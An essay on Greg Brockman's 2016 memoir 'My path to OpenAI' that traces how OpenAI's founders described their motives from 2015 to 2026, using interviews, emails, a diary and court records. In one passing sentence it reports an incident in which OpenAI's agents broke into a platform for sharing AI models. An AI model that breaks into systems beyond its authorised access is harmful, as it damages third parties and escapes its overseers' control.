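# Greg Brockman's "My path to OpenAI" and OpenAI's founding motives

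## What the 2016 post says and who wrote it

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer who helped found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and is now its president. In May 2016, when OpenAI was five months old and he was its chief technology officer, he published a short essay called "My path to OpenAI" on his personal blog. It is a memoir of how he came to leave Stripe, an online payments company, and start an AI laboratory. The essay is still online. The blogger Reece (2026) found the site in August 2026, when Brockman posted there for the first time in several years, and could still read the old entries.

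"My path to OpenAI" is a short piece of autobiography, but it matters as historical evidence because so few people were in a position to write it. In a later post, Brockman traces OpenAI to a dinner in August 2015, when it was still only an idea. He lists those present as Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator; the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever; himself; and "a handful of others". Musk and Altman have since gone to court against each other, and readers have to keep their quarrel in mind when reading anything a founder wrote after it began. In 2016 Brockman had no lawsuit to win and no change of course to explain, since OpenAI set up its first profit-making company only in 2019.

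OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its long-term concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever defined it as automated systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI safety means keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. People took AGI seriously in 2015 in large part because of deep learning, which means training large neural networks (programs made of many simple, adjustable units) on data so that they learn from examples what no programmer has written down. Deep learning's successes from 2012 onwards had revived the ambition to build AGI, which many researchers had put aside.

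### Before OpenAI

Brockman did not come from AI research. His early work was in mathematics, and in high school he placed sixth in the 2007 Science Talent Search, an American competition, with a paper on number sequences that the *Fibonacci Quarterly* later published (Society for Science, *About Greg Brockman*). He expected to stay in mathematics. In a 2023 interview with the University of North Dakota, he recalled wanting to work on a hundred-year horizon and thinking that if anyone used a result of his during his lifetime, it wasn't abstract enough.

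Programming changed that. He went to Harvard, moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped out in 2010 to join the founding team of /dev/payments, a startup later renamed Stripe. He joined as an engineer, but in *#define CTO*, Brockman writes that he came to spend his days writing guides to the company's culture, settling in new people and running the recruiting programme, until a colleague described his job as full-time "early employee". Stripe made him CTO in 2013, a title that by his account only described the work he was already doing. He helped the company grow from four people to nearly 250.

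When Brockman wrote the 2016 essay, he had experience building software and teams but was not yet a machine learning practitioner. In a later post, he admits that for OpenAI's first three years he dreamed of becoming a machine learning expert but made little progress.

### Turing and the weather chatbot

The essay begins in Brockman's gap year between high school and college. He writes that he started programming seriously that year after reading "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He was excited by the prospect of a program that would understand something he, "as the code's author", did not.

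Turing's paper is best known for a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed it as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer. The roboticist Brooks holds that Turing meant the game purely as a rhetorical device, but it became the "Turing Test", the default way of thinking about when general AI would have arrived. It also led to annual contests among chatbots that had no use beyond trying to pass the test. A teenager who started on a chatbot after reading the paper was following its most famous part.

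Brockman's phrase about code and its author fits a different part of the paper, the closing pages on learning machines. There Turing asks how anyone could produce a program good enough to play the game. He estimates that writing it all by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years. His alternative is to write a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educate it. The teacher sends the machine signals of reward and punishment. The programmer builds the machine so that it becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Over many lessons its behaviour drifts towards what the teacher wants. The programmer writes the procedure that changes the rules, but not the resulting rules. Turing notes that, oddly, the teacher will as a result often have very little idea of what is going on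 inside the pupil.

In an ordinary program, by contrast, the author can in principle trace every step back to an instruction they typed. A successful child machine could fairly be described as code that understands something its author does not. Brockman knew the passage by 2025. *Greg Brockman's advice for AI Engineers*, a set of notes on a talk he gave that year, reports that he cited Turing for the lesson that nobody will ever write all the rules, so one should build a machine that learns them. In the essay's opening, he names the paper and the feeling it gave him but doesn't mention the child machine, so whether the passage struck him when he first read it is a guess.

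"How hard could it possibly be?" Brockman asks of the chatbot, and he soon ran into difficulty. He got it to talk about the weather "very convincingly" but could get it no further, because wherever he looked, nobody seemed to have a technique that would make it really work. He does not explain in the opening how he built the program, but the difficulty is a familiar one. A programmer can foresee most of what people will type about one narrow subject and prepare replies, but each new subject needs its own preparation, and ordinary conversation covers all of them. Turing had proposed to get around this problem by teaching the machine. Brockman left college in 2010, so his gap year came well before the deep learning results of 2012, and a newcomer searching for a usable method in those years would have found little.

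Brockman shelved the chatbot. He writes that he had concentrated ever since on creating "systems that can have a real impact".

### Understanding without learning

In college, Brockman writes, he found that the field of programming languages captured what had drawn him to AI. A compiler translates code into instructions that a machine can run, and a static analyser checks a program for mistakes without running it. He writes that either one could "understand" a program in a way that he could not, and then put that understanding to use. His interest lasted, and on his homepage he lists among his projects a static checker that finds wrongly named items in Ruby programs.

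A traditional compiler doesn't learn. People write its rules by hand, and it outperforms them only because it can track far more facts about a long program than a person can hold in mind. If compilers satisfied the same interest as AI, the young Brockman was attracted to something broader than Turing's learning machine, or than intelligence in any human sense. He liked programs that could find what he couldn't, and he wanted them to be useful to someone. Neither is in itself a reason to found an organisation devoted to AGI, since both would have been equally good reasons for a career in developer tools.

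The opening paragraphs don't mention AGI, safety, rival companies, money or the nonprofit form, all of which later became contentious. The closest they come to the benefit of humanity is the phrase about real impact, which concerns the size of an effect rather than who gains from it. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because the memoir has only reached college and has had no occasion to bring up a laboratory's legal structure. They support no conclusion about the essay as a whole. Readers in May 2016 could also find most of these topics in the launch statement from five months earlier, in which OpenAI promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" and, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Showing that Brockman acted out of curiosity rather than fear would require evidence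 about his thinking in 2015, beyond what he read in the year after high school.

The post also tidies the story somewhat. According to his homepage, Brockman spent much of that year off before college writing a chemistry textbook, so the chatbot was not his only project. The 2016 post, which he wrote as CTO of an AI laboratory, traces his interest in programming to Turing, but he has given other accounts elsewhere. In his farewell post on leaving Stripe, when he was about to start a company, he wrote that the joy of "creating something from nothing" drew him in. In a post from the time of the image generator DALL-E 2, which urged engineers to move into machine learning, he wrote that he first got into software engineering to build large systems with a direct effect on people's lives. These accounts can all be true, since most people have several reasons for liking what they do, but each suits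 its occasion rather well.

### The farewell to Stripe, a year earlier

That farewell post is the best available check on the 2016 essay, since Brockman wrote it while he was making the decision that the essay looks back on. OpenAI did not yet exist in May 2015, so his account could not be shaped by knowing how things turned out.

*Leaving Stripe* never mentions AI. Brockman explains that he had made himself dispensable about six months earlier and could have shaped any role he liked at the company, but the more he looked into it, the more he found that "I was yearning to create something of my own". He felt that he had learned most of what Stripe could teach him about starting a company. With no critical role to abandon, he had a rare chance to leave, and he thought he would always wonder what might have been if he didn't take it. He quotes Altman's point that life is not a dress rehearsal.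 He says he has not decided exactly what he will build and invites people to get in touch. The press accepted this explanation, and Business Insider's *One of the first employees of $3.5 billion startup Stripe is leaving* presented him as leaving to form his own company.

At the end, Brockman says that for now he means to explore some ideas that he has had in mind "for as long as I've been programming". On its own, the sentence could refer to many things, including the startup ideas that he says he tried without success throughout college. The ideas sound very much like AI when the sentence is read alongside the 2016 essay, in which serious programming starts with Turing and a chatbot, but he wrote that essay when he already knew what he had gone on to do.

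Later testimony favours the AI reading. Lopatto (2026), covering the 2026 trial for The Verge, reported Brockman's evidence that when he was leaving Stripe he told Altman he was thinking about doing "an AI thing". The conference organiser AI Engineer, summarising his 2025 talk, says he kept noticing stories about deep learning while still at Stripe in 2013 and 2014. Both recollections date from about a decade after the events. However, colleagues and investors would have read his public farewell post, and he could easily have left a half-formed plan out of it. Most likely, he was thinking about AI in May 2015, probably as one of his main interests, but had not committed himself. The only reason he gave publicly for leaving was that he wanted to start something.

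His other posts between the two dates also suggest that he was looking for something to do next. In one he praises the Recurse Center, a retreat where programmers work on projects of their own choosing. He writes that he had always thought he would attend if he had three months to spare, and that he now has that kind of time. In another he announces that he is joining the board of Stellar, a digital currency project that Stripe had helped to launch, and praises it as a nonprofit that produces open-source software. So Brockman already knew of a nonprofit technology venture that shared its work openly by the time he was helping to run one, though the post is not enough to show that OpenAI's legal form came from Stellar. Separately, Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 about getting someone other than Google to build AI first, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman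 and OpenAI blog)*.

### A memoir by a recruiter

Brockman published "My path to OpenAI" about a year after he left Stripe and nine months after the dinner. The events of 2015 were recent enough for him to remember well, and enough other participants were around to object to anything plainly false. His gap year was most of a decade earlier, and there is no comparable check on his account of it.

What Brockman forgot is probably a smaller problem than what he chose to leave out. A large part of his job in May 2016 was hiring. He writes elsewhere that after the dinner he and Altman set about "rallying a team", and he had run recruiting at Stripe for years. He also calls it a founding principle of OpenAI that it values engineering and research equally, so the laboratory needed good programmers who had never trained a neural network. The essay opens with Brockman as that kind of programmer, who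 loves AI, fails at it because he lacks the technique, and makes useful software instead. A reader with the same history could easily conclude that OpenAI might have a place for them too. None of this makes the story untrue, and the failed chatbot sounds like something that happened. But someone writing for prospective colleagues has every reason to dwell on fascination and purpose, and little reason to discuss rivalry, pay or who will be in control.

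For that reason the essay is good evidence of the motive Brockman was willing to give in public, and weaker evidence of what actually moved him. It also covers only one of several founders, and perhaps not the one who set the direction. In his later post on the August dinner, Brockman writes that everyone came with ideas, but Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI" for humanity's benefit. He describes a more modest wish of his own that evening, to contribute however he could.

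## How the founders explained their motives in public, 2015 to 2026

Before he wrote the memoir, Brockman had already signed a much more direct explanation of what OpenAI was for. He and Sutskever, its research director, announced OpenAI in a statement on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a financial return. They argued that deep learning had started to produce outstanding results on problems such as speech recognition and translation, and that AI would probably keep overcoming its limitations until, in the extreme case, it matched people on virtually every intellectual task. The field had surprised its own researchers so often that nobody could predict when this would happen, they said, so it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put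 "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

The founders worried here mostly about who would control the technology, and much less about how it might go wrong. Their argument makes sense only if they doubted that existing laboratories would put everyone else first, although they named no rival. Altman had named Google in his email to Musk that May. They wrote nothing about how to make a powerful system safe, and they used "human-level AI" instead of AGI. They were also recruiting, and said they hoped OpenAI's goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field".

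On launch day, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, posted OpenAI's statement as a press release. In that copy, Brockman and Sutskever want AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's website the sentence now ends at "as possible". The Institute had no obvious reason to add a word to someone else's press release, so OpenAI probably either cut "safely" later or published two versions at the time. The website version contains no form of the word "safe" and attaches no condition to the wish to spread AI widely.

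The founders made a more careful commitment to publishing than the press coverage suggested. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances public. Brockman and Sutskever had written only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that OpenAI would share its patents, if it had any. Their wording strongly favours openness but leaves room for exceptions. People who accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to publish everything are holding it to the press's version of the commitment.

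### Brockman's first interviews

When talking to reporters, Brockman sounded like someone setting up a scientific institute. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, from December 2015, he spoke of broad and even benefits, but he explained the nonprofit by saying that researchers without investors to satisfy could work on problems for years or decades, because "you can't rush" breakthroughs. His model was Xerox PARC, the California laboratory that developed much of what became the personal computer, including the graphical interface and the mouse. That model suits a programmer who wants a place where good people can do ambitious research better than it suits someone whose main fear is a dangerous invention.

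He said much the same the following April, weeks before the memoir. In *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI*, High (2016) began by asking which advances would most benefit humanity. Brockman replied by explaining why deep learning was exciting. He said programmers no longer had to work out the code for each problem, because a general architecture could learn from data, and some vision systems already classified objects better than people did. He added that self-driving cars were only a matter of time and that household cleaning robots were beginning to look possible. High lists the "promise versus the peril of AI" among the subjects they discussed, so Brockman wasn't avoiding the topic of danger. But when High asked about benefiting humanity, he first described what the technology could do, which fits fairly well with how he comes across in the memoir.

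### Safety moves to the front

On 20 June 2016, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals under a new mission, "to build safe AI" and to spread its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. SiliconANGLE's *Musk's OpenAI plans on building a household robot and AI agent* (2016) reported that the post carried the names of Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. Brockman therefore signed a mission that began with safety within weeks of publishing a memoir whose opening never mentions it, which is a reason not to read too much into the omission.

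The new wording also changed what OpenAI promised to share. The launch statement was about distributing AI itself, as an extension of "individual human wills". The June version was about distributing the benefits, a phrasing Brockman had already used with Business Insider. A laboratory that kept its best system locked away could still hand out medicines, money or cheap services that the system produced, but it could hardly give everyone the AI. I doubt many readers noticed the change in 2016, but the later wording is much easier to reconcile with secrecy.

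The next revision appears on an early mission page, from when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with a full-time staff of 60. The mission was now "to build safe AGI", and the rest of the sentence barely changed. OpenAI also explained there why people who worry about AGI would want to build it. It expected that working at the front of the field would let it influence the conditions under which AGI would be created.

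Brockman's own account from these years is less strategic. In "#define CTO OpenAI", which appears on his blog between the May 2016 memoir and a March 2019 essay, he explains that he had spent a long time looking for a role in which he could have a large impact by writing code. He found it only when he stopped looking for a role and sought "a problem more important to me than my role within it". He is less specific about what made the problem important, and he credits Musk and Altman with the vision of safe AI.

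OpenAI released its Charter in 2018 and still publishes it as the principles behind its mission. The founders had previously described something they would build, but the Charter defined the mission as an outcome, ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI directly but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that outcome.

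Fearing a late-stage race that left no time for precautions, OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise would typically apply once a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is stronger evidence of motive than a slogan, because it specifies a circumstance in which OpenAI would have to give something up. It is weaker evidence than a contract, because OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave no test for deciding whose values were aligned.

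In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever described the risks of AGI more fully than the launch statement had. They compared AGI to a company that is extraordinarily good at its job, since a company can do a lot of good but can also cut down rainforests or sell cigarettes to children. They worried that an operator might give AGI the wrong goals, that malicious people might subvert it, and that an economy might grow out of control without improving anyone's life. Because it had been so hard to add security to the Internet after it was built, they wanted to deal with these risks before AGI existed. They saw the possible gains as just as large, and gave the example of a network of computerised doctors with more clinical experience than any human could accumulate.

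The essay ends with a personal note from each author. One had spent 16 years on deep learning, so he must be Sutskever, and he wrote that he had come to expect AGI might arrive in his lifetime. Brockman wrote that "making AGI go well is the most important problem I can imagine contributing towards". Here he finally gives something close to safety as his own reason for working at OpenAI, but he was writing in the present tense in 2019, which doesn't establish what he was thinking in 2015. Brockman and Sutskever (2019) were also announcing the company through which OpenAI would take investors' money, which gave them a reason to remind people of the mission.

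### Openness acquires conditions

The founders' stated policy on openness became steadily more restrictive. In June 2016 they still wanted to share OpenAI's "plans and capabilities along the way". On the early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit" but expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. By the time of the Charter, it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

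The first famous test was GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in early 2019 but held back the full version. Brockman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that the decision could have gone either way. Some people thought OpenAI should obviously release the model and others thought the opposite, and he took the disagreement as a reason for caution. He worried about fake news and abusive messages, but mostly he saw GPT-2 as practice for handling more dangerous models. Computer security researchers had spent a long time working out how to disclose flaws responsibly, and AI researchers had no equivalent custom.

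Altman was less comfortable with the episode in 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he conceded that the model was "probably" totally safe and said he regretted some of the language OpenAI had used. He understood why people called it hype and fear-mongering, but denied that this was the intention.

The safety argument for secrecy was therefore public when OpenAI was a nonprofit with a few dozen staff and no products. This is evidence against the theory that the company invented the argument later to protect its products. It doesn't settle what motivated any particular decision after 2019, because by then OpenAI often had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the same things private.

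### Explanations under pressure

From 2024, the founders explained their motives in court as well as in public. In response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) described its mission as building safe and beneficial AGI and helping to distribute the benefits broadly. A year later, OpenAI (2025) claimed in a court filing that its "one mission" since December 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. This is fair in substance, since the launch statement mentioned both human-level AI and the good of humanity, but the wording comes from 2018. The goal in 2015 was to "advance digital intelligence", which is narrower than ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Musk gave a simpler account on the witness stand. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI to the day Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist".

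Altman's account is the least solemn. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports that he pursued Sutskever to get him to join. When Stratechery asked about his personal motive, Altman said that building AGI and making it "a net good force in the world" would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could do. He called the mission "completely consistent". He said OpenAI had been a nonprofit because the founders expected to run a research lab and publish papers, and had no product or plan for one. With hindsight, he said, he would have set it up differently.

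That explanation fits poorly with the launch statement, which describes the nonprofit form as a safeguard that frees the research to concentrate on human benefit. In his 2015 interview, Brockman said it also protected long-term science. The founders may have had several reasons for choosing the form, and a lab with nothing to sell loses little by giving up profit. But by 2025 Altman was defending OpenAI against the charge that it had betrayed its nonprofit origins, and his defense was easier to make if the nonprofit had never meant very much.

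Brockman gave his fullest account in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. By 2015, he recalled, he was thinking a lot about AI safety, which was "more philosophy at the time", and he ran a weekly reading group at Stripe on thought experiments posted online. He thought he could do nothing more worthwhile with his working life than make AI turn out even "slightly better". He had also always wanted to start a company. Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, sent him to Altman for advice, half hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Within minutes, Brockman and Altman found that they were both thinking about doing something in AI. Altman proposed the nonprofit. Brockman said that OpenAI's corporate structure had since changed a great deal but that its mission was "invariant".

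| Statement | Date | Motive given | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch statement | December 2015 | Benefit to humanity, free of financial return | Damage "if built or used incorrectly"; "safely" in one copy |
| Business Insider, Brockman interview | December 2015 | Long-term science and broad benefit | "Get it right" |
| Brockman, opening of "My path to OpenAI" | May 2016 | Programs that understand what their author does not; "real impact" | None |
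| OpenAI, technical goals | June 2016 | Wide and even benefits | "Build safe AI" |
| Brockman, "#define CTO OpenAI" | Between May 2016 and March 2019 | A problem more important than his role | "Safe AI", as Musk and Altman's vision |
| OpenAI, early mission page | Before March 2019 | Influence over how AGI arrives | "Build safe AGI" |
| OpenAI, Charter | 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone, whoever builds it | Promise to assist a safety-conscious rival |
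| Brockman and Sutskever | March 2019 | "Making AGI go well" | Deal with risks before AGI exists |
| Stratechery, Altman interview | 2025 | Excitement and positive impact | AGI as a "net good force" |
| Stratechery, Brockman interview | September 2026 | AI going "slightly better"; starting a company | Weekly safety reading group |

Throughout the period, the founders said they wanted to benefit humanity and spread that benefit widely, although they dropped the word "evenly" after the early mission page. OpenAI has more recently argued that a future with broadly distributed power is also safer, which brings back some of the spirit of 2015. The founders began citing the fear of a race and the need for large sums of money later. Over time, they spoke less about the PARC ideal of scientists left alone to do science and about their pride in not having to pursue a financial return.

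### Checking the 2026 account against the memoir

Much of what Brockman said in 2026 fits the essay he wrote ten years earlier. He still cites Turing, and now says the child machine was the part that struck him, which the essay's opening doesn't specify. He adds that when he asked his Harvard professors about doing AI research, they showed him language programs built from hand-written grammatical rules, which he thought were plainly not what Turing had in mind. His disappointment would help explain why the essay moves so quickly from a failed chatbot to compilers.

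Brockman's account of how he began to program has shifted a little. In the essay, reading Turing inspires him to start building a chatbot. In the interview, he first learns to code because he needs a website for his chemistry textbook, and his great early thrill is making a table that sorts itself when someone clicks on a column. The first thing he built that attracted users was a competitive chatbot game, which drew 1,500 visits in a day and may have been related to the weather chatbot. This doesn't contradict the essay, but it makes Turing one of several influences on a teenager who liked making things that other people used.

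The essay's opening paragraphs, which stop in college, don't mention the reading group, the wish to make AI go slightly better or the meeting with Altman. An omission is evidence against a later claim only to the extent that the writer would have mentioned the matter if it were true. In 2025, Brockman told Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he became interested in AI through the stream of deep learning stories on the technology site Hacker News and the clever college friends he found working in the field. He didn't mention safety there either, but Collison had asked how an outsider could have known that AI was about to work, and a reading group on AI risk would have been an odd answer to that question.

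"#define CTO OpenAI" is a harder case because Brockman was describing the founding itself, and he credited Musk and Altman with the vision of safe AI. If he had spent months leading discussions of AI safety, this would have been a natural place to hint at it. He may have been being generous to OpenAI's two co-chairs. In 2026 he had less reason to credit Musk, who had become an opponent in court. He also had more reason to say he had cared about safety all along, because Stratechery's interviewer was pressing him on security in the period before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models.

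The reading group probably happened. Brockman's account is specific, and he would be foolish to make up weekly meetings at a company full of potential witnesses. Only he can say how much the group had to do with his leaving Stripe, and he was judging that eleven years later. His account of the conversation with Altman agrees with what he told the court earlier in 2026, but this is weak corroboration because both accounts are his own recollections from the same year.

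The word "invariant" is harder to accept. The hope of benefiting humanity survived every revision, but OpenAI's part in achieving it changed, as did its promises about sharing its work. Later in the interview, Brockman applied his old personal standard to the whole organisation and said OpenAI exists to push the technology in "even a slightly more positive direction than it would without us". Almost any strategy can pass that test, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI.

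### The dinner and the offsite

Brockman has given different dates for the founding dinner. In "#define CTO OpenAI", he puts it in August 2015, but in 2019 he told Fridman it was in July. He also recalled that the guests spent the evening discussing whether it was already too late to start a lab with the best people. In December 2015, Business Insider paraphrased him as saying that OpenAI turned from theory into reality "this past January". That is very hard to believe, because he was still undecided about what to build in his farewell to Stripe in May, and the error may well be the reporter's.

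The change in how the founders described OpenAI's origin is more interesting than the month's difference between July and August. In the earliest version, only months after the events, Brockman said OpenAI grew out of "a bunch of conversations". His later blog post described one dinner, with a guest list and a clear vision. In 2025 Altman gave an account closer to the first. He said there were many dinners in 2015, several of them with Musk, and that one had become mythologised because a lot of people happened to be there. He confirmed that the purpose of that dinner was to talk about AI.

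Altman's account and the earliest version are probably closer to the truth. In December 2015, Brockman had no reason to describe one decisive evening as a series of conversations, whereas a founding story is more appealing when it has a specific place and date. If the project took shape over months of talk, the vision Brockman attributes to Musk and Altman on one night may be partly a summary of what the whole group came to believe, and he may have contributed more to it than he suggested.

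Accounts of an offsite meeting in Napa also conflict. Brockman said in an April 2026 podcast that the meeting produced a three-step technical plan, which OpenAI had followed for a decade. Altman remembers a research lab that didn't know what to do and lacked even a "sketch of an idea". He was talking about both business and research. The two accounts may be compatible on business, since Brockman told Collison that OpenAI pursued the technology with no idea how anyone would apply it, but they still conflict on research. Brockman may remember the plan as more definite than it was because it worked.

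## What emails, a diary and court testimony show about the motives

Musk's lawsuits led to the release of emails and private notes, which are better evidence of the motives than people's memories of a dinner. He sued OpenAI in a state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a federal one, Musk v. Altman, in August. OpenAI publicly defended itself by posting emails it had selected, in March and December 2024. Many more emails came out through the federal case, along with private notes of Brockman's that Musk's lawyers call his diary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the notes in January 2026, when she refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. The case went to trial in Oakland that spring.

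Almost all of this material became public because someone thought it would help them win. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes more of the same notes, in which Musk is planning a change much like the one he later sued over. He is working out how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and the founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

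### Google, safety and recruitment, 2015 to 2016

The earliest message, which Musk's lawyers later put before the court, is from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone to develop it before Google did. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people who built it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

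In 2025 Altman explained the nonprofit by saying that the founders had no product or plan for one. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, his reason was that the technology should belong to everybody. But he was also pitching to Musk, who was rich and feared Google. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". It's hard to know how much of the argument about Google Altman believed and how much he wrote to persuade Musk.

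A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest to him. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Researchers could still make a lot of money, but from Y Combinator equity, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk answered "Agree on all".

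Musk was less agreeable in November, when Altman described the legal structure. He thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives, and that it would probably be better to have a standard company with a nonprofit alongside. OpenAI (2024) published this email to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start, and it does show that. The email is also evidence that Altman and Brockman weren't planning in 2015 to get rich from OpenAI, though OpenAI doesn't mention this. Their most important backer had suggested a commercial structure before the launch, and they went ahead without one.

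Brockman's emails from these months mix idealism with recruitment, and he seems to have meant both. On 22 November he sent Musk a draft of the launch statement, saying he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company" and that this was the best way to bootstrap OpenAI into a leading research institution. Musk wanted something with more appeal to the general public. By 8 December, though, Musk was telling Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and "Not sure Greg totally gets that". With that complaint he sent draft opening paragraphs that already contained the freedom from financial returns and the "extension of all individual human wills". Because some of the best-known phrases in the statement Brockman and Sutskever signed were in a draft Musk sent, the statement is a poor guide to Brockman's private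 reasons.

Musk also supplied the famous $1 billion figure. The draft had mentioned $100 million, which he thought would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce the larger commitment and promised to cover whatever other people did not provide. In its court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. According to the judge's order, Musk gave roughly $38 million of that, including $12.7 million for office rent. Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer had earlier put the figure at about $45 million. Brockman wrote in an early fundraising email to Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, that he was personally donating $100,000. *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026) reports that he never made that donation.

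The founders were more candid about openness in private than in public. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied, copying in Brockman, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

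Brockman took a similar position in March, when a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He proposed to answer that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He also hoped that if many AI agents had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. He therefore had a considered position on dangerous AI, or at least one he was willing to give a magazine, two months before he published a memoir that opens with a chatbot.

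### Compute and control, 2017

OpenAI's need for money grew quickly in 2017. Its researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that larger experiments kept producing better results. In June Sutskever told Musk that to compete, a laboratory now needed a cluster of machines at least 10 to 100 times bigger than before. In July he estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. He meant this to be encouraging, but $10 billion was about 75 times what OpenAI would raise in donations over five years.

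Talk of a for-profit began at almost the same time. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sent Musk a three-stage path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company doing research and hardware, and eventually a government project. The timing supports OpenAI's claim that the cost of compute drove the change, since the estimate and the new structure appear within days of each other in messages that were not written as evidence for a court.

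Control was the harder subject. Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly fixed on owning between 50 and 60 percent. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly and wanted only about a quarter of the votes on an eventual board of 16. He had a public benefit corporation registered on 15 September. Local News Matters reported that jurors at the trial heard about a proposal from Brockman and Sutskever to give Musk a bare majority and themselves 11 percent each.

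On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Nearly two years after OpenAI's founding, two of Altman's co-founders were unsure what he wanted, so historians are unlikely to be more certain.

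They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" within two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pushed back on control because they thought their equity was good enough and saw no reason to worry. OpenAI published this admission in 2024. It complicates the company's story that its founders turned Musk down to protect the mission, because by their own account the prospect of money had, for some weeks, made them more willing to give him the control he asked for.

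Musk ended the talks the same day. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis reported that Brockman would like to continue with it too. Musk then tried to interest them in joining Tesla, and in February 2018 he left the board.

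That January Brockman had written to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. The judge later listed this among the assurances Musk received. Brockman was repeating a phrase that Musk, a donor, had used himself. In the notes of the September call, Musk says they must not "lose moral high ground". Brockman's line reads like a statement of principle, and he did write in the same email that their duty should be to humanity.

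### Brockman's diary

In the most quoted diary entry, which concerns Musk's terms, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". The entry appears in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The judge had to read the evidence in Musk's favour at that stage, so her account of what the entries might mean is not a finding.

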